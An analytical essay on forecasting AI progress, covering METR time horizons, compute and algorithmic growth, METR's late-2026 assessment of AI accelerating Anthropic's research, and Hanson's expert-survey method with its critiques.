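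The single S-curve failed almost immediately. Claude Opus 4.5, released days after the last model in the preprint's data, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the old tasks. METR posted that figure in December 2025, before the preprint's date of 9 February 2026. On 20 February METR added Opus 4.6, whose corrected horizon of 12 hours is more than three times the implied ceiling. The two-part model did better on timing, but it followed an exponential with a seven-month doubling time that was already too low, and the ECI kept rising through September 2026.

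The method used to fit the single S-curve made a plateau more likely to appear. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so a tenfold miss counts the same for an early model as for a recent one. The S-curve fit instead minimised squared errors in the horizons themselves. By that standard, missing a two-hour horizon by 20 minutes is as bad as missing GPT-2's two-second horizon by 20 minutes, a 600-fold error. The last few models therefore determine the shape of the curve, and over a short period almost any growth looks like a straight line.

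Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth were, and they described continued exponential improvement as plausible. METR's reason for not fitting an S-curve still holds. When a series shows no sign of slowing, tiny changes in the data produce very different ceilings, so a forecaster can learn almost nothing from the fitted ceiling.

They use their two-part model to ask the more useful question of whether another advance on the scale of reasoning will arrive in time, but they leave the answer to people who know the field.

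### What feeds the trend

The research model is a reason to look at the inputs that drive a trend before extending it. AI developers have been increasing both the computing power they use to train models and the efficiency of their algorithms, and these gains multiply. If a company uses 3.5 times as much computing power and its algorithms need a third as much for the same result, it has about ten times as much "effective" computing power.

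*METR Time Horizons* reports Whitfill and colleagues' finding that training computation has grown three- to fourfold a year. Todd estimates that the price of computing power usually falls around 30% a year. Together these imply that spending on training has grown 2.1- to 2.8-fold a year. Estimates of yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency vary much more. Cunningham and colleagues used a threefold gain but also listed a tenfold one, and Gundlach estimated only a 1.5-fold gain for small-scale training.

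| Input | Middle estimate, growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | 2.5-fold | 2.1 to 2.8 |
| Cheaper computing power | 1.4-fold | – |
| Training computation (the two above multiplied) | 3.5-fold | 3 to 4 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold | 1.5 to 10 |
| Effective computing power | about 10-fold | 4.5 to 40 |

On the middle estimates, and measured on a logarithmic scale, algorithms supply 47% of the growth, spending 38% and cheaper computing power 15%.

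Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a 2013 study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked at areas including chess and Go programs, factoring large numbers and machine learning. She found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much to progress as better hardware.

The split gives a rough idea of what would happen if budgets stopped growing. If every 2.7-fold gain in effective computing power adds 6.5 ECI points, as Cunningham and colleagues estimated for algorithms, the middle estimates imply about 15 points a year, close to what Epoch measures. This match is weak confirmation at best, since the 6.5 itself comes from the past relationship between computing power and scores. Without growth in spending, the rate would fall to about 9.5 points a year, not far above the rate before 2024. It would then keep falling, because research on algorithms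 also needs computing power.

The growth rate of inputs has changed before. Training computation doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, according to an OpenAI analysis that Kwa and colleagues cite. It grew more than elevenfold a year, about three times the later rate. Capabilities sped up in 2024 despite the slower growth in computation, so a forecaster who watched only computing power would have missed the speedup.

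For now, AI companies have the money to keep increasing their spending. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. But spending that grows 2.5-fold a year rises a thousandfold in under eight years, which would turn a $1 billion training run into a $1 trillion one. *METR Time Horizons* expects this growth in spending to end around 2030. Rising prices for computing power could end it sooner. Todd found that these prices had risen by 30% in four months, when they would normally have been falling.

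### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

Erdil objects that a trend line needs a score to start from, and the most important abilities may not have one. Besides the 2016 table, he cites Frey and Osborne, who wrote in 2013 that what computers could do would depend on whether programmers could write out the procedures. This seemed sensible until neural networks learned tasks whose steps nobody could write down. He also points to robotics and remote office work, where AI systems did so badly in 2025 that a straight line through their scores might have put success decades or centuries away.

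METR's method partly answers this because it places easy and hard tasks on one scale. A model that fails every one-hour task still has a horizon, perhaps of a few minutes, that can grow. Suppose someone in March 2023 had known only METR's original estimates for GPT-2 (two seconds) and GPT-4 (5.4 minutes). The line through those two points reaches one hour in February 2025, the month Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a horizon of 56 minutes. With METR's revised figure of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, the line reaches one hour in September 2025, about seven months after that release.

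However, nobody could have drawn that line in 2023, because METR chose its tasks later, when it was clear that AI companies were good at improving their models' software skills. The reply also works only where hard tasks are longer versions of easy ones. Designing a useful AI evaluation does not seem to be a longer version of an easier task, and a forecaster cannot extend a trend from a score of zero useful designs.

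Erdil's alternative also has problems. He assumes that finding algorithms as good as the brain's will take between the computing power the field has already used, at most 10^30 operations, and 10^45, his upper limit for what evolution could have used. He treats every power of ten in between as equally likely. If the field's total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover 3 of the 15 powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of finding such algorithms by then. He halves that to allow for mistakes in the model. An upper limit of 10^39 would have given 33% instead of 20%. Trend lines are better for abilities with a record, but for the rest a forecaster has to use a method like this or admit ignorance.

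### What a score means

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that steady lines on graphs often continue for another year or two. But in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that nobody knows which point on the line corresponds to which ability. A forecaster might correctly predict a language model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, and still have no idea how well it will play chess. They argue that forecasters likewise don't know which point on the line corresponds to AI being able to kill everyone.

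Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a related complaint about claims that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall. Such claims need a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of extra heat, and he argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is an example of this problem.

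Time horizons are partly a response to this problem, since "tasks that take a person 12 hours" means more to most people than 167 ECI points. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as a threshold because new employees often begin to be useful after about that long, and because a system that could do any month-long task as well as an expert could write large applications or make scientific discoveries.

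METR's time horizons are much less exact than they look. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and models do worse on messier work of the same length. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, says that horizons on OpenAI's real research tasks are growing far more slowly than METR's. A forecaster can therefore use the trend to estimate roughly when AI will pass a given length of well-specified software task. Predicting when a particular danger will arrive also requires a forecast of what such a system could do in the world, and the trend provides very little evidence for that.

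## Evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research

Time horizons and the ECI show how fast AI models are improving but not why, and to judge whether the recent rate will last, a forecaster needs to know why. If AI companies sped up by spending more, the rate depends on their budgets, but if their models now do part of the research, each better model could push the rate up again. The companies hold most of the evidence on this. The most complete outside review of it so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026.

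### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on interviews with about 15 Anthropic employees and on internal data about benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and use of AI. METR staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

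The main public measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which also covers models that nobody outside Anthropic has used. METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On this measure, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two. Based on this and other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

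METR limits this conclusion to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. Chan and Huamani report this caveat in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, along with disagreement among METR's staff on some points.

Including unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of these models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter thezvi that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal models make that argument hard to maintain. The absence of unreleased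 models may be why Epoch's public frontier, which was still rising by about 16 points a year in September, shows no comparable trend break.

### Twice as fast as what?

The 1.9 is a ratio:

speed-up = AECI points per year since October 2025 / AECI points per year from March 2024 to October 2025

The ratio of the recent rate of progress to the earlier rate can be high because recent progress was fast or because earlier progress was slow. Any error in the scores of late 2025 changes both rates, because that date ends one period and starts the other. Suppose Anthropic's models gained 15 points a year for the 19 months up to October 2025, about 24 points in all, and then 28.5 points in the following year. The ratio is 1.9. If the October 2025 models were really four points better than their scores showed, the earlier rate rises to 17.5 points a year, the later rate falls to 24.5, and the ratio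 drops to 1.4.

METR also gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, compared with 1.9 for Anthropic alone. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have understated its progress, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores would be inflated and the estimate for Anthropic alone would be better. Across METR's other analysis choices, the speed-up ranges from 1.1, which is hardly a break in the trend, to 2.9.

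In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam suggests another reason to doubt the baseline. He argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. A company that is behind can advance faster than the leader for a while by adopting methods its competitors have already shown to work. If Naam is right, Anthropic's rate of progress should fall once it has caught up. Another year of AECI scores would help test this, if Anthropic publishes them.

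The baseline could also be too fast to count as normal. It begins in March 2024, just before progress across the field sped up by around 90%. If Anthropic had followed the field, its current rate would be about 3.6 times the rate before 2024. So someone who believes that reasoning models caused a temporary burst in 2024–2025 should find a doubling of that pace more surprising.

Anthropic's safety policy uses a stricter comparison. To meet its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI instead of more computing power (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic told prospective investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment,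 thinks it already has. But the fastest earlier rate was presumably faster than the average for March 2024 to October 2025, so METR's doubling doesn't quite establish that Anthropic has met the threshold.

In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the document, in which the central estimate was a speedup of just under two times and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in that version. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the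 company's early warning threshold.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. This answers a worry that Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised when Mythos Preview came out, which was that Anthropic might simply have trained an unusually large model. In that case, Anthropic's scores would have jumped once and then returned to a slower pace.

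Ruling out training computation still leaves other inputs, such as researchers, data and computing power for experiments. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding if the extra money went mainly to things other than training.

The timing also raises doubts about the 80% figure. The acceleration began in October 2025, when AI probably contributed much less to Anthropic's research than it did a year later. METR accepts this and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. For the estimate to hold, those causes must have faded as AI's contribution grew, keeping the overall rate about the same. That could easily have happened, but METR's reasons for believing it are among the parts of the assessment that Anthropic removed.

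METR also looked for anything that might stop progress within the next twelve months. It examined limits on algorithmic progress, training computation, computing power for experiments, and data, and found no evidence of a significant bottleneck. METR is not confident in this assessment, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. The assessment is also of little use for predicting progress after 2027, when budget growth could slow.

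### What staff report and what their code shows

Anthropic's employees think that AI has made them more productive, and their estimates keep rising. In a company survey in March 2026, the median answer was that AI made them four times as productive. Later in the year, users of Claude Mythos 5 reported about six times, and users of the best internal model reported about 12 times in informal Slack polls.

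Self-reports like these have a bad record. In a METR experiment that randomly assigned coding tasks to be done with or without AI, experienced open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey in May, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. A fourfold gain is also easy to misread. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that it would be as useful as employees doing everything, including thinking and attending meetings, four times as fast, and calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

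Another way to estimate the gain is from the amount of code people write. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The company added that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out what it might imply. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and that research output depends on code and everything else in equal proportion:

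gain in research output = (gain in code)^0.5 × (gain in everything else)^0.5

With eight times as much code and no gain elsewhere, output rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times.

The estimated overall gain hardly depends on how easily code can replace other work. If researchers need both in fairly fixed proportions, they will spend less of their time coding as it gets faster, so AI must have sped up coding a great deal for them still to produce eight times as much code. On one such set of assumptions, they code 23 times as fast but spend only 17% of their time on it, and the overall gain is 2.75. If code can easily replace other work, they spend nearly all their time coding but code only 4.2 times as fast, and the gain is 3.1.

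A more serious problem is that AI may write longer code to do the same job. Kwa estimates that the gain falls to between 1.8 and 2.1 if AI's code is 1.83 times as long, a rough figure from METR's earlier experiment, and AI helps less with the most important code. His central estimate is about 2.5, though he notes that some colleagues disagree with his conclusions.

A large gain in productivity per researcher produces a much smaller gain in the overall rate of progress. Cotra explains that if computing power for experiments matters as much as labour, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles the speed at which researchers improve algorithms. Better algorithms account for only 47% of the growth in effective computing power, on the middle estimates for the field's inputs, and AI hasn't sped up the rest. The table applies that share to each productivity estimate.

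| Estimate of the gain per researcher | Gain | Speed of algorithmic progress | Overall rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa, from code merged in spring 2026 | 2.5× | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| Staff survey, March 2026 | 4× | 2× | 1.5× |
| Polls, users of Mythos 5 | 6× | 2.4× | 1.7× |
| Polls, users of the best internal model | 12× | 3.5× | 2.2× |

The last row is close to METR's doubling, and halving the polls' answer to allow for exaggeration would still give an overall speed-up of 1.7. These are upper estimates in one respect, because they leave out the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. Cotra estimates that Anthropic at first needed a gain from AI of around four to nine times to double its rate of progress, and that it now needs perhaps ten times to keep the rate doubled, because hiring has not sped up to match. So the gain from AI would have to keep growing to sustain the new rate.

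Cotra finds it striking that her figure of ten is close to the 12 that staff report. I give this agreement only modest weight because the polls were informal and her calculation starts from METR's doubling, so it can't confirm that the doubling is real.

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Readers can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative, as their agreement allowed. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the conclusions depended on it, and METR kept control of the conclusions.

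Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a fuller defence by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would harm Anthropic commercially and show competitors how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

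The argument about helping competitors is reasonable for the details of training methods but weaker for some of the other evidence, such as survey results or each team's share of the progress. Naam called the cuts irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress, and pointed out that OpenAI had published much more detailed data on how its own models perform. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all, but wants Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

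METR warned that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The AECI trend and the 80% figure therefore differ in quality as evidence for a forecaster. The trend comes with an interval and a list of alternative analyses, while the 80% figure comes from researchers who say they are unsure of it and who saw evidence that others can't see.

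### A forecast that missed the speed-up

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from METR's figures that AI now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If the overall speed-up is 2 and AI accounts for 80% of it on a logarithmic scale, AI's part is 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and other causes supply the remaining factor of about 1.15.

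Their model had made this look very unlikely. Less than three months earlier, they had used it to forecast how much AI would speed up progress by November 2026. Even the most aggressive version, which used Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions, gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more. The model included the effect of AI doing research, so it was more than a simple extrapolation. But nobody could observe that effect directly in the years when AI did little research, so the settings that controlled it were largely guesses.

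If a model gave a result less than a 4% chance, either the model or the result may be wrong. Suppose a forecaster fully believed the 4%, and suppose METR would report a speed-up this large 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not. She should then think the speed-up has only a 14% chance of being real. If the 20% were instead 2%, that chance would rise to about 63%. How far to revise a forecast therefore depends heavily on how much the forecaster trusts METR's estimate, and most of the evidence for that estimate is hidden.

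Lifland and colleagues relied heavily on this evidence, though they also cite other evidence. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. All of them now expect it in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

They tried several methods. Extending recent growth in the quality of AI's research judgement in a straight line gives the summer or early autumn of 2027, and extending the gains that staff report gives mid-2028. They also reran their model and kept only the simulated histories in which AI's speed-up had reached 1.7 by November 2026. The median date for the superhuman researcher in those was February 2027. It moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

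Their revised forecast depends on the 1.7 much more than these dates suggest. If Anthropic's overall speed-up is 1.3, at the low end of what METR considers unsurprising, and AI's share is still 80%, AI's part is only 1.23. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for this year, so 1.23 would hardly have surprised him. If the overall speed-up is 3, AI's part is 2.4 and even the revised forecast may be too slow.

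The AI Futures model's forecast error shows the risk of estimating feedback from a period when there was hardly any. The revised forecast has the same weakness, because it infers a rapid acceleration from one or two estimates of AI's recent contribution.

### Much shorter horizons on real research tasks

Naam bases his case against a rapid acceleration on how AI performs in companies' everyday work. In September, OpenAI published its models' monthly success rates for January to July on internal research tasks of different lengths, and it extended the series in November. Google DeepMind released a similar chart, for a single period, with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam estimates that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and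 for faults in the models' tools.

Forecasters often estimate a model's 80% horizon from its ECI score, using the rule that about five more points double the horizon. This method predicts horizons of roughly six to nine hours, which is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some of the gap was predictable, because METR measures how long tasks take people who are new to a project. But Naam notes that forecasters expected this to account for a factor of ten at most, which leaves a factor of three or four unexplained.

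A constant gap would not matter much for the rate of progress, because performance on real research tasks would follow the same trend with a delay. By the same rule, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 25 ECI points, which the frontier gains in a little over a year and a half at its recent pace. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. If he is right, forecasts that convert benchmark scores into research ability will be further off every month.

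But four months is a short period, and staff at an AI company give models harder and vaguer tasks as the models improve. This can hold down the success rate even while the models become more useful. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but it has to choose tasks that a computer can grade.

The two findings can both be true. METR says that most of Anthropic's speed-up comes from AI helping researchers, with few fully autonomous contributions so far. A model that reliably finishes only 16-minute tasks can still help a researcher who checks its results and corrects its mistakes. Naam's data are much stronger evidence against AI already being able to do research unsupervised than against a doubling of the overall rate. His data also come from OpenAI and Google, while METR's come from Anthropic.

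Naam (2026) also doubts that the feedback loop will grow strong enough to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimated in September that it would have to be five to ten times stronger. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues found that the loop fell short of sustaining itself by less than a factor of two, and it used the fourfold productivity gain that staff had reported in March. If the later 12-fold figure is even half right, the loop has become stronger since March. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

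### Discoveries outside the companies

If AI speeds up research in general, the effect should eventually appear in what researchers publish. In the METR note *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush plotted the number of discoveries in public records over time and looked for a change in slope around January 2026, when they thought the effects of AI might start to show. Counting all discoveries, whether or not anyone credits AI, captures the help AI gives people as well as the work it does alone, and avoids relying on company announcements.

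They found three different patterns. Human Progress' *public cyber vulnerability discoveries have accelerated sharply* quotes their observations, which they call very loose.

| Kind of discovery | Change in the rate |
|---|---|
| Security flaws in software | Sharply faster |
| Results in mathematics | Somewhat faster, though hard to measure objectively |
| Optimisations, such as more efficient algorithms | No dramatic change |

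Part of the difference may be that security flaws are easier to check. A program can often confirm one within seconds, so an AI can try thousands of ideas and keep the few that work. A new algorithm, however, has to beat many earlier ones that people have already refined. More people may also have searched for flaws in 2026 because AI made searching easier, which would raise the count even if the tools were no better at finding them.

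Optimisations are the closest of the three to AI research, so the lack of a clear change there fits poorly with a large speed-up at Anthropic. But the note covers only public discoveries, and Cunningham and Rush think AI companies may well be keeping others secret. An AI company has a strong reason to hide a better training algorithm but little reason to hide a proof. The note's coverage also ends in August, before Anthropic finished training two of the three unreleased models in METR's assessment.

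Academic papers show even less of a change. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, examined papers on a large preprint server in June and found that AI was the fastest-growing field and that its titles and abstracts had become more alike. Papers had no more figures, tables or theorems than before, and mathematical papers had no fewer errors than in 2022. The number of papers per author had risen since late 2022, but mostly because each paper had more authors.

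## Expert estimates of distance covered, and how forecasts turned out

Outsiders see only part of what happens inside AI companies, so many forecasters ask researchers what they expect. They can ask when a milestone will arrive, or ask how far the field has come and calculate a date from the answer. Robin Hanson used the second method and estimated that human-level AI was several centuries away, one of the longest forecasts.

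### Hanson's method

In 2012, Hanson began asking researchers who had spent about twenty years in a subfield of AI what share of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. He also asked whether progress had sped up or slowed down. If a subfield covered a share f of the distance in T years and keeps the same pace, then

years remaining = T / f − T

Someone who answers "5% in twenty years" implies that the whole distance takes 20 / 0.05 = 400 years, which leaves 380.

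Hanson worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, and in 2012 he returned to a conference on probability in AI. He guessed that the areas he knew best had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration, and a few other veterans there roughly agreed. If that was typical, human-level AI was at least a century away and perhaps many centuries. Over the next five years he asked specialists he met at conferences and private events for similar estimates. The table combines his notes with AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) and adds the year in which each subfield would reach human level at a constant pace.

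| Subfield | Researcher, year asked | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Human level at a constant pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in AI | Hanson and others, 2012 | 5–10% | none | 2192–2392 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | none | 2392 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | none | 2192 |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | – | 2093 |
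| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall, 2013 | under 1% | – | after 3990 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | under 1% | faster | after 3990 |
| Early human vision | Timothy Meese, 2014 | 5% | slower | 2394 |
| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | slower | 2195 |
| Big data analysis | David Kelley, 2015 | 5% | faster | 2395 |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | faster | 2196 |
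| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | faster | 2396 |
| Understandable explanation | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | under 0.5% | – | after 5990 |

Boi Faltings and Kautz also said that AI had passed human level at constraint satisfaction twenty years earlier. Constraint satisfaction means finding values that meet a list of conditions, as in timetabling.

The method is attractive because researchers report on something they watched happen. Nobody has to guess which ideas will solve the remaining problems, which is why Hanson called the result an outside view.

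### How much depends on who answers

In 2016, AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers a similar question. It asked them to compare where their area stood when they started working in it with where it would have to be for software to have roughly human-level ability at the tasks the area studies, and to estimate how much of that distance the area had covered. AI Impacts left out answers of 100% or more and applied Hanson's division to the rest, counting the years from 2020.

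| Who answered | Number of people | Median years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | about 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, 20 or more years in the field | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, 10 or more years | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 24 | 2044 |

When AI Impacts showed Hanson the shorter result, he pointed out that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field, and suggested applying the same limit to the 2016 answers. Doing so raised the median from 36 years to 142, which explains some of the gap, though only eight people qualified.

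Hanson's restriction to researchers with twenty years' experience has some merit. Researchers who arrived during a burst of progress may mistake it for the normal pace, while veterans have seen earlier bursts end. AI Impacts suggests that newer researchers may feel that recent progress is more significant than it is. But it also suggests that most of the progress may have happened recently, and that veterans average it with slower earlier years.

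Both groups could be reporting accurately. Suppose a subfield covered 5% of the distance between 1996 and 2010 and another 15% between 2010 and 2016. Someone who worked in it for the whole period reports 20% in twenty years, which implies 80 more years. A colleague who joined in 2010 reports 15 of the remaining 95 percentage points, or about 16%, in six years, which implies 32 more years. Restricting the sample to veterans therefore means using the long-run rate instead of the recent one, which has been the wrong choice for time horizons.

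The answers included signs of this. Kelley, Kautz and Legault, who spoke to Hanson in 2015 and 2016, all said that their areas had sped up in the previous two to five years. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress was accelerating. Hanson's division leaves this out, and even slight acceleration changes the result. If a subfield covers 5% of the distance in twenty years and its yearly gain doubles every twenty years, the second decade brings about 41% more progress than the first, a difference that someone looking back could easily miss. The time remaining falls from 380 years at a constant rate to 68, or to 39 if the yearly gain doubles every ten years.

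The survey answers were not very careful either. The figures from people who named machine learning as a whole implied human level in 32 years, and those from people who named a narrow subfield implied 44. Machine learning as a whole should not reach human level before its subfields do, so the narrow figure should be the shorter one.

### What a constant pace assumes about computing power

Hanson's critics Mark Xu and Carl Shulman thought people should expect acceleration, because the inputs to AI had been growing exponentially. They gave the example of a savings account that starts with $1, earns 10% a year and has a target of $10 billion. The account passes $1 billion, a tenth of the target, after about 217 years. Dividing 217 by a tenth gives an estimate of 2,170 years to reach the target. But the account reaches $10 billion in year 241, only 24 years later, so the estimate is about nine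 times the actual time. Measuring progress by the logarithm of the balance would have given the right date.

They then worked out how much computing power Hanson's figure assumes. In the decades before his survey, the price of computation had fallen tenfold about every 7.7 years while the world economy grew by around 3.5% a year. Whatever progress AI made in twenty years, it made while the computing power people could afford grew roughly 800-fold. Keeping the same pace for 372 years, with the same growth in inputs, requires

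10^48 (cheaper computation) × 10^5 (a larger economy) = 10^53 times as much computing power

OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest model when Xu and Shulman wrote, took about 10^23 operations to train. Human-level AI would therefore need about 10^76, 10^31 times Erdil's upper limit on the operations evolution could have used to produce the human brain. All the sunlight that has ever hit the Earth could not power that many operations on ordinary computers. Nobody thinks building human-level AI is this hard, so "5% of the way" cannot mean that the other 95% will take nineteen times as much of everything.

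Xu and Shulman concluded that researchers' sense of distance covered rises slowly at first and then very fast. Human evolution suggests the same pattern. Chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of evolutionary history, and their brains are more than a tenth the size of ours. But few people would say that a laboratory that built an AI as capable as a chimpanzee had come 90% of the way to human ability.

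The objection is weaker against the other medians. Extending the inputs over 142 years gives about 10^43 operations, which Xu and Shulman found very high but arguable. The medians of 24 and 36 years may instead be too short, because they are based on years when the computing power behind the largest models grew about tenfold annually. Nobody could pay for thirty more years of that growth, so progress would slow unless another source of progress replaced it.

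Someone could also argue that AI lacks ideas that no amount of hardware would supply, which would make the 10^53 figure irrelevant. Hanson can't use this defence, because he has suggested that better algorithms often come from having the hardware to test more ideas. He has also measured the remaining distance as about twenty doublings of the world economy over three centuries. That makes his calculation consistent, but it commits him to the view that human-level AI needs a world economy about a million times as large as today's.

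### The subfields in 2026

Hanson's respondents answered between 2012 and 2017, so some of their answers can now be checked. The clearest failure is in language, where even Cardie's answer, the most optimistic in the table, put human-level processing in 2093. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, AI was writing high school essays by 2022. Within about a year, people had trouble naming a standard language-processing task on which they clearly outperformed the best models. Covering the remaining 80% of the distance in ten to thirteen years means progressing six to eight times as fast as in the previous twenty.

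Progress in analogical reasoning was similar, at least on the field's own tests. Mitchell's field used puzzles such as "if *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *ijk* change to?", and language models were solving most of the simple ones by the early 2020s. It is debatable whether this is human-level analogy, but it is far more than the few percentage points that a constant pace would have added. Husfeldt's answer is harder to judge. Chatbots now explain almost anything in plain language, but when they explain their own answers, they may not describe how they reached them.

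Robotics comes closest to supporting the method, since AI systems were still very poor at robotics tasks in 2025. But Dollar and Legault had both reported accelerating progress rather than a constant pace. Meese's entry may not belong in the table, because he studied human vision and may have been judging how well scientists understood it.

None of this establishes that human-level AI is near, because an area can reach the goal it had twenty years earlier while the larger goal moves away. *The AI Progress Paradox* gives the example of self-driving cars. Sixteen years after a successful 2007 competition for driverless vehicles, companies were still discovering situations nobody had planned for, such as a car driving into wet concrete and people disabling cars by putting traffic cones on them. The essay also argued, in 2023, that AI's victories were all on tasks that take a few minutes and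 need no context. AI has since reached time horizons of many hours, so the point about length no longer holds, but the point about context still fits AI's weaker results on companies' real research tasks.

### When researchers give a date

Asking directly for a date has also produced failed forecasts, and the oldest well-known example erred in the opposite direction from Hanson. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take about ten trillion operations a second. Extending the trend in computer prices, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. He was roughly right about the hardware but wrong to expect human-level AI along with it. The fastest supercomputers passed a thousand trillion operations a second in 2008, at a cost of around $100 million,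 so $10 million bought more computing speed than he had predicted.

Moravec correctly extrapolated the growth of computing power but misjudged what machines would be able to do at a given level of it. This was partly because running a brain-sized program takes much less computing than finding the right program, and researchers in 2010 had neither the algorithms nor the budgets for that search. His mistake is also a reason for caution about Xu and Shulman's argument. Computing power can rule out Hanson's estimate of centuries without establishing a specific date.

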